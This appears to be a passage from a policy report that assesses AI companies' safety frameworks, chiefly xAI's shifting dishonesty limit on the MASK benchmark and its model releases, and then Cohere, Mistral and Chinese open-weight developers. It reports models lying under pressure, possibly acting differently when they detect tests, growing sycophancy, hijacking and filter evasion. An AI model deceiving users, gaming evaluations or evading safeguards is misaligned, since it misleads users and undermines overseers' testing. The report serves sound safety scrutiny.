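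On the available evidence, Naver's framework looks least like an empty copy, because the company created a team and rewrote the framework around work that the team can do. But Naver also moved furthest from the severe risks that frontier safety frameworks are meant to address. G42 has the most complete text, but its advisers' skill may account for much of that, and a well-drafted document is little evidence of who tests the models. Magic's framework was probably the best suited to its company's size when it was written. It is now the most urgent to check, because it was designed for a company far behind the frontier and Magic has been catching up. Magic could resolve most of the doubt by publishing a single LiveCodeBench score.

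## xAI: ample money, few safety staff

xAI develops the Grok chatbot. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, merged it with the social network X in 2025, and merged it with the rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. It has one of the largest computing budgets in the industry, and SpaceX gives it a richer parent to help pay for chips and electricity.

xAI's safety team seems to have been tiny. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, put it at "only a few" people, and the AI Safety Index panel later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Neither assessment comes from xAI. Magic, with 23 employees, could fairly say it had nobody to spare for building evaluations. xAI could have paid for a large team, so where it fell short of its framework, the reason must be its spending choices or trouble recruiting and keeping people.

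### Five versions and no changelog

xAI's first draft framework (2025) came out on 10 February 2025, the month of the French summit, and xAI's second draft (2025) followed ten days later with almost the same text. Both covered only future models "not currently in development". xAI later disclosed that it had begun training Grok 4 in about September 2024, so the drafts didn't apply to the model it released that summer.

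The drafts contained a table of limits on benchmark scores, but the limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. xAI said it would choose the real numbers later and planned to publish an updated version within three months.

| Version | Measurable limits | What changed | Material changes: weakened / strengthened / added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 February 2025 (drafts) | Placeholders only | Almost nothing between the two | 1 / 0 / 0 |
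| 20 August 2025 | Dishonesty below 1 in 2 on MASK, and answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Capability limits and the promise of external red teams gone | 17 / 10 / 7 |
| 30 December 2025 | The same two | A statement of compliance with California's SB 53, and more detail on security and audits | 1 / 3 / 5 |
| 30 June 2026 | None | Structure and terms from the EU's Code of Practice | 24 / 10 / 10 |

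The counts in the last column come from Zhu, who treats removed commitments as weakened. Of the seven companies that have revised their frameworks, only xAI never published an account of its changes, so readers have to compare the documents to find them.

Some changes between xAI's February 2025 draft and its August *Risk Management Framework* (2025) are easy to miss. In the draft, xAI wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In the August version, it wrote that it "may" do so. xAI also promised in the draft that external red teams would attack Grok's safeguards. In August it still promised to keep evaluating its defences against attack, but no longer promised that outsiders would carry out the attacks.

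The August version did contain real safety work, and few companies have published anything as specific. With SecureBio, RAND and others, xAI had identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should refuse detailed help, and it described filters built around those steps.

xAI published the December version, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI seems to have pasted much of it from the August document, because an old footnote and page number interrupt one sentence. The error is harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody read the final text closely.

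### A limit on lying

MASK, the benchmark behind xAI's best-known criterion, measures whether a model will say something it doesn't believe when given a reason to. For each of the 1,000 questions, the tester puts the model in a situation that rewards a lie, then asks about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. An answer counts as a lie if the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies.

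In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester separately asks the model the same question in its ordinary role as an assistant. The model has lied if it tells the visitor that the zoo has living mammoths but tells the tester that it doesn't.

In August 2025, xAI adopted a dishonesty rate below 50% as its loss-of-control criterion for deploying a system. Its February drafts had given "<50%" as an example of what the limit might be.

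The limit was even weaker than it sounds, because evasions, refusals and cases where the model has no settled belief don't count as lies. A model could lie on 490 of 1,000 questions, dodge 400, answer 110 truthfully, and pass. The AI Lab Watch critic pointed out that Grok 2, an earlier model, lied on 63% of questions and was honest on only 14%.

A stricter threshold would not have fixed the main problem, which is that MASK mostly tests whether a model will lie because its instructions push it to. The criterion was meant to address a model that deceives people in pursuit of its own aims. Such a model could behave perfectly in a test it recognised, and an advanced model could probably recognise the mammoth question as a test. xAI acknowledged in the same framework that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

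The criterion set a numerical threshold on a public test, so anyone with access to the model could check whether xAI had met it. Many better-written frameworks can't be checked this way.

### Grok 4 and the missing safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, in an hour-long demonstration in which Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level". The day before, Grok had posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), nobody mentioned this during the demonstration, though Musk had said separately that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the problem would be fixed.

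xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) says that xAI did not respond when asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but did not give the results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

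xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the new framework. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored 47% on finding mistakes in biology protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On troubleshooting virology experiments it scored 60%, compared with 22.1%. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had installed filters against help with biological and chemical weapons.

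The delay mattered because Grok 4 had expert-level scores in biology. According to the AI Lab Watch critic, the model had no meaningful guardrails at launch. If that is right, the public could use it for up to six weeks before xAI protected it properly. Anthropic, by contrast, had its stronger safeguards running when it released Claude Opus 4 that May.

Grok 4's scores also exceeded every example limit on dangerous knowledge and skill in the February drafts. On virology, it scored 60% against an example limit of 15%. xAI dropped those limits in August without explanation. There is a reasonable case for dropping them, because a cap on a model's underlying ability no longer serves much purpose once the company relies on safeguards to make the model safe. But that case depends on the safeguards working, and the critic found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for instructions on making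 a nerve agent after xAI had published the card. It stopped doing so about a week later.

xAI did not break its own framework by releasing Grok 4 this way, because the drafts excluded the model. It had also signed the Seoul commitments, which called for transparency about risk assessments but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The clearest failure against a written text was the updated framework, which arrived three months later than planned. Even that was a stated plan, not a firm promise.

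In the card, xAI originally named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as the tester that had found Grok 4 weaker at hacking than a human professional. A day or two after publication, xAI deleted the name but kept the finding and left the card's date unchanged. Nobody has publicly explained the deletion.

### Models above the limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated 26 August, six days after xAI adopted the MASK criterion. The new model, which writes and runs code, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released it anyway.

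| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |

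The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest breach in xAI's record. The criterion had no exception for coding models, and the model did not meet it in xAI's own test, so the finding doesn't depend on critics or anonymous sources.

xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also noted that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in every dangerous skill it had measured. The second point is a fair reason to think the release did little harm. The first is less convincing, since xAI wrote in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. A coding agent can also act on a computer, which makes it an odd kind of system to excuse from a rule about loss of control. In a separate test, attackers managed to hijack the model 26.9% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4.

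xAI's drafts and its December framework allow that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risk a particular benchmark identifies. xAI could have made that argument openly. Instead, it didn't mention that the model had failed the criterion.

Grok 4 Fast broke the criterion in one of its two modes, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Customers could use the failing mode by itself, though xAI might say that the system as a whole passed. In another part of the August framework, xAI wrote that it directly instructed its models not to deceive users, but it admitted in the card that the instructions deployed with Grok 4 Fast contained no such line. When xAI added one in a test, dishonesty fell to 21% with reasoning and 54% without.

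This shows how little the criterion required. Adding one line cut the rate in the first mode by more than half, yet xAI released the model without that line and advised developers with sensitive applications to add it themselves.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) puts both modes just under the limit, though both were less honest than Grok 4. The model also told users what they wanted to hear more often. On a test of whether a model gives in to a user's wrong suggestion, the rate rose from 7% for Grok 4 to 19% with reasoning and 23% without. xAI had named this tendency as a loss-of-control risk but had never set a limit for it.

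xAI also used the Grok 4.1 card to correct an error. It had described its earlier tests of harmful requests as covering several languages, but a mistake in the settings meant that only the English prompts ran. The earlier cards had reported that the models answered almost no harmful requests. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of them. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the mistake, which had gone unnoticed through three model cards.

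It is harder to tell whether xAI met its other limit, on restricted biology and chemistry questions. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of biology questions and no chemistry questions, within the limit of one in 20. When attackers added text designed to confuse the filter, it missed 20% of biology questions and 12% of chemistry questions. xAI never specified whether the limit applied under attack. The model might also have refused some questions that the filter missed.

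xAI's model cards are a good indication of what its safety work could and couldn't do. Most of the tests are public benchmarks that a few engineers with plenty of computing power can run automatically. The cards contain no trials of how much Grok helps novices, and the critic noted that xAI reported no expert red-teaming of its safeguards. Both kinds of testing need experts' time more than computing power.

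### The images on X

Around the turn of 2026, users flooded X with sexualised images of real people, made with Grok without the subjects' consent. Some allegedly showed children. Governments around the world began to scrutinise the company. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that, after initial delays, xAI said it had updated Grok to block such images.

This was a serious failure, but it fell mostly outside the framework. xAI published the December version at about the time of the scandal and focused it on catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, meaning incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping control. Even full compliance with those parts of the framework would not have stopped the images.

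Two broader statements in the framework do apply. xAI wrote that it trained and instructed its models to refuse requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes that severely harm others. It listed such crimes in the Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast model cards, and the first entry was creating or distributing child sexual abuse material. If Grok produced such images, the safeguard failed, though xAI's promise to train its models to refuse did not guarantee that they always would.

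The other statement looks worse in hindsight. xAI cited its monitoring of Grok on X, where it said it was "observing and rapidly responding", as evidence of how well it could manage risks in real time. The images spread on X, and the fix came late. xAI was describing its response to the severe risks in the framework, so the late fix did not strictly break a promise. But if a company is slow to notice a harm that anyone on its own site can see, there is less reason to trust it to notice subtle harms.

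### The departures of February 2026

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced on 10 February 2026 that he was leaving. Tony Wu, another co-founder, had announced his departure the day before. By then half of the twelve founders had left, most of them within a year. In his message, Ba thanked Musk, wrote that he would "stay close as a friend of the team", and made no complaint about safety.

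Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", in which the company "had to part with some people". Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation, which The Decoder summarises in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many colleagues had become disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", and that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

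Musk's explanation and the former employees' account can both be partly true, since a company can reorganise to move faster and lose people who think it already moves too fast. Former employees also complained that xAI was only catching up with its rivals, and several who left were starting companies with money from the SpaceX merger. So the departures alone don't show that people left over safety.

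The claim of "zero safety" is also literally wrong, since xAI had run tests, installed filters and published model cards. It is more plausible as a description of how little weight safety carried, because xAI released a model that had just failed the company's own criterion. The claim about Musk's motives rests on one anonymous source. It would explain why such a rich company had so few safety staff, but the model cards and frameworks cannot confirm it.

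Ba's departure matters for the framework whatever his reasons, because a company with only a few safety staff can lose much of its knowledge of how to carry out its framework when the founder who oversees them leaves. xAI had assigned each risk to a "risk owner" responsible for audits, but did not publish the owners' names. It is unclear who took over Ba's safety work.

### What xAI wrote in June 2026

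xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, no longer has the MASK criterion or the limit on restricted questions. xAI now decides whether each risk is "acceptable", with a safety margin, using an overall judgement of the evidence. A result of 71.9% on MASK would not contradict anything in this text.

xAI had already begun to move away from the old test. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, it used a modified version of MASK, although the framework then in force still named the original. A company may have good reasons to improve a flawed test. But changing it while leaving the limit at one in two makes results before and after the change impossible to compare.

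Much of the new text follows the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which xAI cites in two footnotes. The sections run from risk identification to risk analysis to a decision on acceptance. METR's template uses the same order, but the Code is the more likely source because xAI cites it and repeatedly uses its term "systemic risk". The December version had likewise followed a California law. Coercive isomorphism would predict this pattern, in which each rewrite follows the latest rule that applied to the company.

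On paper, the new framework is more complete. xAI now promises to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, which fills two gaps METR had found in the earlier text. xAI also added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, took cyberattacks more seriously, and based its security on a published US government standard, with outside evaluations of its controls. In August 2025, it had simply asserted that its security could stop a motivated non-state attacker, and within about a week Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository.

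An assessor who counts elements would therefore probably score xAI's June text higher than the earlier ones, even though outsiders can check less of it. xAI refers to "risk tiers" for each danger without setting them out. It may have given regulators a fuller version, but the public has no level to compare a result with. The June text also omits the five steps towards a weapon and the names of the organisations that helped to identify them. xAI previously wrote that it worked with governments, testing firms and academics to find such steps, but now writes only that it "works to identify" them.

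The new text also implies much more work. xAI promises "state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models, modelling risks and estimating their probability. The methods it lists include human trials, simulations, expert panels and community consultations. A few people could run MASK in an afternoon, but they could not do all of this well for four kinds of danger. However, xAI says only that it "may" use many of these methods, so a modest effort might still comply. The framework does not name a person or office responsible for the work.

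### The state of xAI's safety work in late 2026

xAI has continued to publish model cards since the departures. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it describes the main purpose of the document as setting out what the model can do and where it is most useful. That is a reasonable aim for a product guide, but it gives safety a smaller place than in 2025, when xAI opened the Grok 4 card with its duty to reduce risks.

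xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, is more encouraging. It covers jailbreaks, child safety and requests for help with weapons, so xAI now reports on the kind of harm that the image scandal exposed. Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected several results, including those for MASK and self-harm, and listed the corrections in a dated changelog. Somebody at the company was evidently still checking the tests, and xAI could easily do the same for its framework.

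These cards don't show whether xAI has rebuilt its safety team. Evidence that it has would include a named successor to Ba, a list of outside testers with their findings, or a launch that xAI delayed because of a test. The first yearly assessment under the new framework, due by the end of June 2027, could provide more evidence. But xAI has promised only to document the results, so it may not publish them.

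## Companies that did not copy: Cohere, Mistral and Chinese open-weight developers

xAI published the kind of document that others expected and then released a model that failed it. Some companies never adopted the leaders' rule at all. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI to businesses, wrote a different kind of framework. Mistral, the leading French developer, and several Chinese companies have published none, although some of them promised to. Most of these companies also let anyone download the weights of their models, which makes parts of a standard framework unworkable however many staff they have.

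### Cohere's framework for business customers

Cohere released *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* in February 2025, in time for the French summit. In the announcement, Cohere (2025) wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks". It looks at risks that people can already observe or measure, and judges each one in the setting where a customer uses the model. Cohere rated four examples.

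| Possible harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Deliberate misuse of a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Deliberate misuse of a model that writes code | Low | High to very high |

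The two low ratings depend on the controls that employers place on their own staff. Cohere acknowledged that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

Cohere also defended its decision to set no thresholds for catastrophic risks, arguing that the research was immature. It said that studies of biological weapons considered access to information but ignored the other steps an attacker would need, and did not systematically compare models with the internet. This was a reasonable criticism of much of the work published by then, but flaws in the evidence of danger did not show that models were safe. Three months later, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that it would help a novice build a biological weapon. Cohere has not revised its framework since.

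Cohere considers a model safe to launch if its tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions. A small team can apply this rule with little effort, and it suits harms such as biased summaries, where a worse score means a worse product. It doesn't work for dangerous abilities, because a model that has become much better at finding software flaws would count as improved and pass.

Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on a launch to its chief scientist. Before major releases, outside firms run penetration tests, in which they try to break into the software around the model. Most of this is ordinary good practice for a company that sells software to banks, so Cohere can probably follow its own framework. The framework scored 8% in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the lowest of the twelve assessed.

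Cohere had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The wording quoted by the Future of Life Institute lets companies define these thresholds partly by "deployment contexts", so Cohere could legitimately consider its customers' settings. But it fell short of the commitments by never naming a level of severe risk that it would refuse to accept, though it was open about this and gave reasons that readers can dispute.

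The framework's reliance on employers' controls has since become harder to defend. On its website, Cohere advertises Command A+, its most powerful language model, as "available open-source". Someone who downloads the model at home has no employer monitoring their use, so Cohere can't assume that malicious use is unlikely.

### Gomez's argument about who writes the rules

In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay published by the company on 13 September 2026, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, argued more broadly against following the leading companies. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies writing them for the world. Gomez wrote that these companies also want to control the pace of development and are asking governments to relax competition law so that they can, which the essay calls a cartel.

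Gomez's main comparison is with credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status because it needed reliable bond ratings for its own rules. It published no criteria for other agencies to qualify, and after 25 years there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they graded, and later gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, which won an exemption from competition law in 1985 by arguing that they needed to control who sold and serviced cars because cars are complex and safety-critical.

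The comparison is a good warning for designing an inspection system. If governments approve a short list of AI evaluators, they should publish the entry criteria and make sure evaluators don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they grade. But the small number of agencies was only part of the problem. Issuers chose and paid the agencies, so having more agencies might have made it easier to shop for a generous grade. Opening AI standards to more companies would not remove that kind of conflict of interest.

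The comparison also fits today's main rules less well than Gomez implies. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, and California's legislature passed SB 53. The Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds, and Cohere did so. The largest companies also don't always act together. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere and most major AI companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models in July 2026, but Anthropic did not.

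On 29 September, two weeks after the essay, executives of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This supports Gomez's concern, because the commitment is much closer to self-regulation by a few firms than the EU's Code is.

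Cohere has a commercial interest in this dispute because it presents itself as an alternative for governments and companies that don't want to depend on Silicon Valley. Fortune (2026) reported that Cohere's merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha would create a company worth about $20 billion. Gomez's cartel charge could still be right. Zack Kass, a former executive at OpenAI, one of the accused companies, makes a similar charge in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), but he calls coordination on safety "a very hard problem". Gomez's critics can fairly press this point, because a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

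Choosing who writes the rules also doesn't settle what the rules should cover. A committee that included Cohere, Mistral and a dozen governments would still have to decide whether developers must test if their models can help someone develop biological weapons.

Gomez's view of the dangers seems to have changed. In 2023 he called debates about human extinction an "absurd use of our time" (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction*). The 2026 essay warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, and that a model able to find flaws in a company's own code can find them in someone else's. By Cohere's own standard, this is now an observable risk, so the company could add a threshold for cyberattacks to its framework without accepting anything it considers speculative.

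### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. In late 2025, METR listed it among the signatories that had not published one. The Future of Life Institute had found no framework by 3 June 2026, and Zhu's count in September did not include one. Mistral appears to have published none since, which would make it almost 22 months late.

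Mistral's failure to publish a framework is a clearer breach than most of those in the frameworks other companies published, because the promise was specific and had a deadline. It has also done Mistral little harm. Critics can quote a published framework against the company that wrote it, but Mistral's critics can only point out that it hasn't published one.

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". EU law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in this category. Mistral Large 4, the company's new flagship, has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), training it on more than about 34 trillion tokens would have passed the threshold. That amount is plausible for a model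 of this size, but only Mistral can confirm whether it used that many.

If Large 4 is above the limit, Mistral needed a framework before putting it on the market, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains in its comparison of Chinese and foreign rules. Mistral would also have to give the AI Office a Model Report assessing all four compulsory risks. Releasing the weights would not exempt it from these requirements. But a signatory shows its full framework to the AI Office, and the public may see a summary at most. Mistral could therefore have a private framework that satisfies the Code and still be breaking the promise it made at Seoul.

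Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026, letting customers use the model through its own service. It released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of extra training that raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral presented Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, with the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders".

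The tests Mistral advertised measure how useful Large 4 is. Mistral does not appear to have published results on whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or on what it will do after a user has retrained it to stop refusing. The cybersecurity results are also a concern, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. Mistral may have run more tests privately, but a hospital or bank deciding whether to worry about the release cannot tell.

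Mistral's earlier models give some reason for concern. In May 2025 an American AI security company tested two that handle images as well as text. Davies (2025) reported that the models suggested ways to persuade a minor to meet for sex, and to change the nerve agent VX so that it would last longer in the environment. Companies that sell AI security have a reason to publicise such findings, and Large 4 is a different model. Still, testing before release should catch these failures.

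Mistral has done some safety work that suits its business. In August 2026 it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against a policy the user writes (SiliconANGLE, *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models*, 2026). A company that runs Large 4 on its own servers can put Shieldstral in front of it. That should help honest businesses prevent accidents and misuse by their customers, but an attacker running a private copy of Large 4 would leave Shieldstral out.

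On 9 November, eleven days after releasing the Large 4 weights, Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed, including Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with six countries. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Mistral can shut down its own service, but not the copies of Large 4 that people have already downloaded. The promise of outside testing is more useful because Mistral could keep it in full for its next model.

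### Chinese signatories and the rules they follow instead

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, was one of the original Seoul signatories, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. All three missed the same deadline as Mistral. They were on METR's list of companies without a framework in late 2025, and the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had none in June 2026. The lack of a framework may matter less for 01.AI, because it has largely moved from training its own large models to building business products on other developers' models.

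Chinese developers also face national rules that came before the Seoul commitments. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk, most of which concern content, fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly target such harms and contain little on catastrophes.

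Companies under these rules have good reason to build teams that test a model's answers about politics, and much less reason to hire virologists. This fits the theory of coercive isomorphism. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers similarly wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation, and called deferring entirely to the government on extreme risks "complete passivity".

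Chinese companies have made their own safety pledges. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards with methods such as red-teaming, and fix the weaknesses they find. An update in July 2025 added five signatories and extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI "in frontier fields". It also calls for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.

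These pledges cover some of the same work as a frontier safety framework, but as Zhang and colleagues describe them, they don't say what result would make a company withhold a model. The public also sees little of what companies do to keep them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill at cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. If the report is right, DeepSeek does some of the work without a public policy that would tell outsiders what to expect, which is the opposite problem to that of a company with an empty framework.

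A Chinese company that wanted a framework could adapt a Chinese one instead of copying an American one. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for other developers. It uses two kinds of threshold. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

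One of the framework's red lines is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework names public benchmarks for measuring this, including WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A small team could run that test in a day but would still need experts to judge whether a high score means the model could help with laboratory work. The framework also covers cyberattacks and loss of control, and recommends predicting a model's abilities before training it.

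None of Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek had published a framework based on this text by June 2026, so a good local template was not enough on its own. Regulation may change that. A national emergency plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require frontier safety frameworks.

China also has public bodies that could do some of the testing. In late 2025 a government-affiliated research academy evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get a model to write a complete attack.

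### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, did not sign at Seoul and is not among the twelve companies with frameworks, but it has adopted a safeguard that few others have described so precisely. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *The Next Web* reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

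By applying the filter, Moonshot gave up performance that some customers would have paid for, which is evidence of serious intent. But the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the model released to the public still passed almost two and a half times as many of the tests as its predecessor.

Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Attacking software depends largely on understanding how programs work, which a coding model has to learn anyway. Making a pathogen depends more on specialised knowledge that a developer can leave out without making the model worse at its main task. In either field, someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material, so a careful developer would try this before release and measure how much of the skill returned.

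Moonshot evidently thought 90.5% was too high and 81% was acceptable, but without a framework, it had not published an acceptable level in advance. Readers therefore can't tell whether it would have released the model at 88%, or what it will do if the next one scores 95% after filtering.

### Which clauses work for open-weight models

Many standard commitments are designed for models that stay on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't keep some of these commitments, and others matter more because it can't correct a mistake.

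| Standard clause | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Protecting the weights from theft | Pointless, though still useful before release |
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | Works only on the developer's own service |
| Filtering requests and answers | Users can run the filter or remove it |
| Withdrawing a dangerous model | Impossible for copies that people have downloaded |
| Testing before release | Works, but must cover what users could turn the model into |
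| Removing dangerous material from training data | Works, and stays with every copy unless someone retrains it |
| Refusing to release above a threshold | Works, and becomes the developer's last safeguard |

Testing needs the most adjustment. A developer that hosts its model can test it with the filters on, because customers will use it that way. The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that someone will remove the filters and retrain the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Meta's framework already calls for testing safeguards on open releases against attackers who can change a model through further training. Such a test takes an engineer and some computing power, and a small company could adopt it without copying the rest of Meta's framework.

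Cohere has a related problem even when it keeps its weights private, because it offers installations on customers' own servers, where it can't access their data or watch for misuse. It tells these customers that monitoring is their responsibility. This can work when the customer is a bank with a contract and a security team, but an open-weight developer has no contract with most of its users and often doesn't know who they are.

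By hosting a model before publishing its weights, a developer can temporarily keep some of the control that open release gives up. It can watch how people misuse the model, invite outside testers, and still withdraw it. Mistral hosted Large 4 for 23 days before publishing the weights, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12, but neither company is known to have used the interval this way. Mistral spent its three weeks making the model better at coding and cybersecurity, so any safety tests from before the preview would have been of a weaker version than the one it released. Open-weight developers could usefully promise in their safety frameworks to repeat the tests on the exact weights they plan to publish.

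### Whether weaker models need lighter promises

A company behind the leaders can argue that its models are too weak to need the leaders' precautions, and in some cases it is right. If a stronger model is already free to download, an attacker gains little from a weaker one, and the weaker model's developer can reasonably spend its time preventing fraud, bias or insecure code. The EU's Code and METR's lighter template both allow for this.

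Trailing the leading models does not make a model safe, because those keep getting more capable. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about seventeen months after Anthropic put its stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. An open-weight model released that day would have been clearly less capable than Opus 4 only if it trailed the best closed models by more than seventeen months.

The best open-weight models are closer than that, trailing by some months overall and by a moderate distance on coding tests. In December 2026 Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo, which passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests. Kimi also led the open-weight models that month on an independent index of overall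 progress, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

Coding scores don't measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, so a follower might still be far behind in biology. It can check with few resources by running public benchmarks, as xAI did for Grok 4. A developer that claims its model is too weak to be dangerous should be able to publish these biology scores.

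An attacker who can't get past Anthropic's classifiers will use the most capable model without such protection. A new open-weight model that is the best of its kind therefore increases what that attacker can do, even if Claude is much stronger. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI, some of them with cheap open models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre added that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security would have stopped nearly all of them, so the harm so far has limits.

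Developers of similar open-weight models can also excuse one another from testing. Mistral described Large 4 as competitive with the strongest open models in the world. If Mistral says that Large 4 adds nothing to what Kimi already offers, and Moonshot says the same about Kimi and Large 4, neither has to test for a danger that both models may share. The comparison justifies lighter testing only if someone has thoroughly tested the other model.

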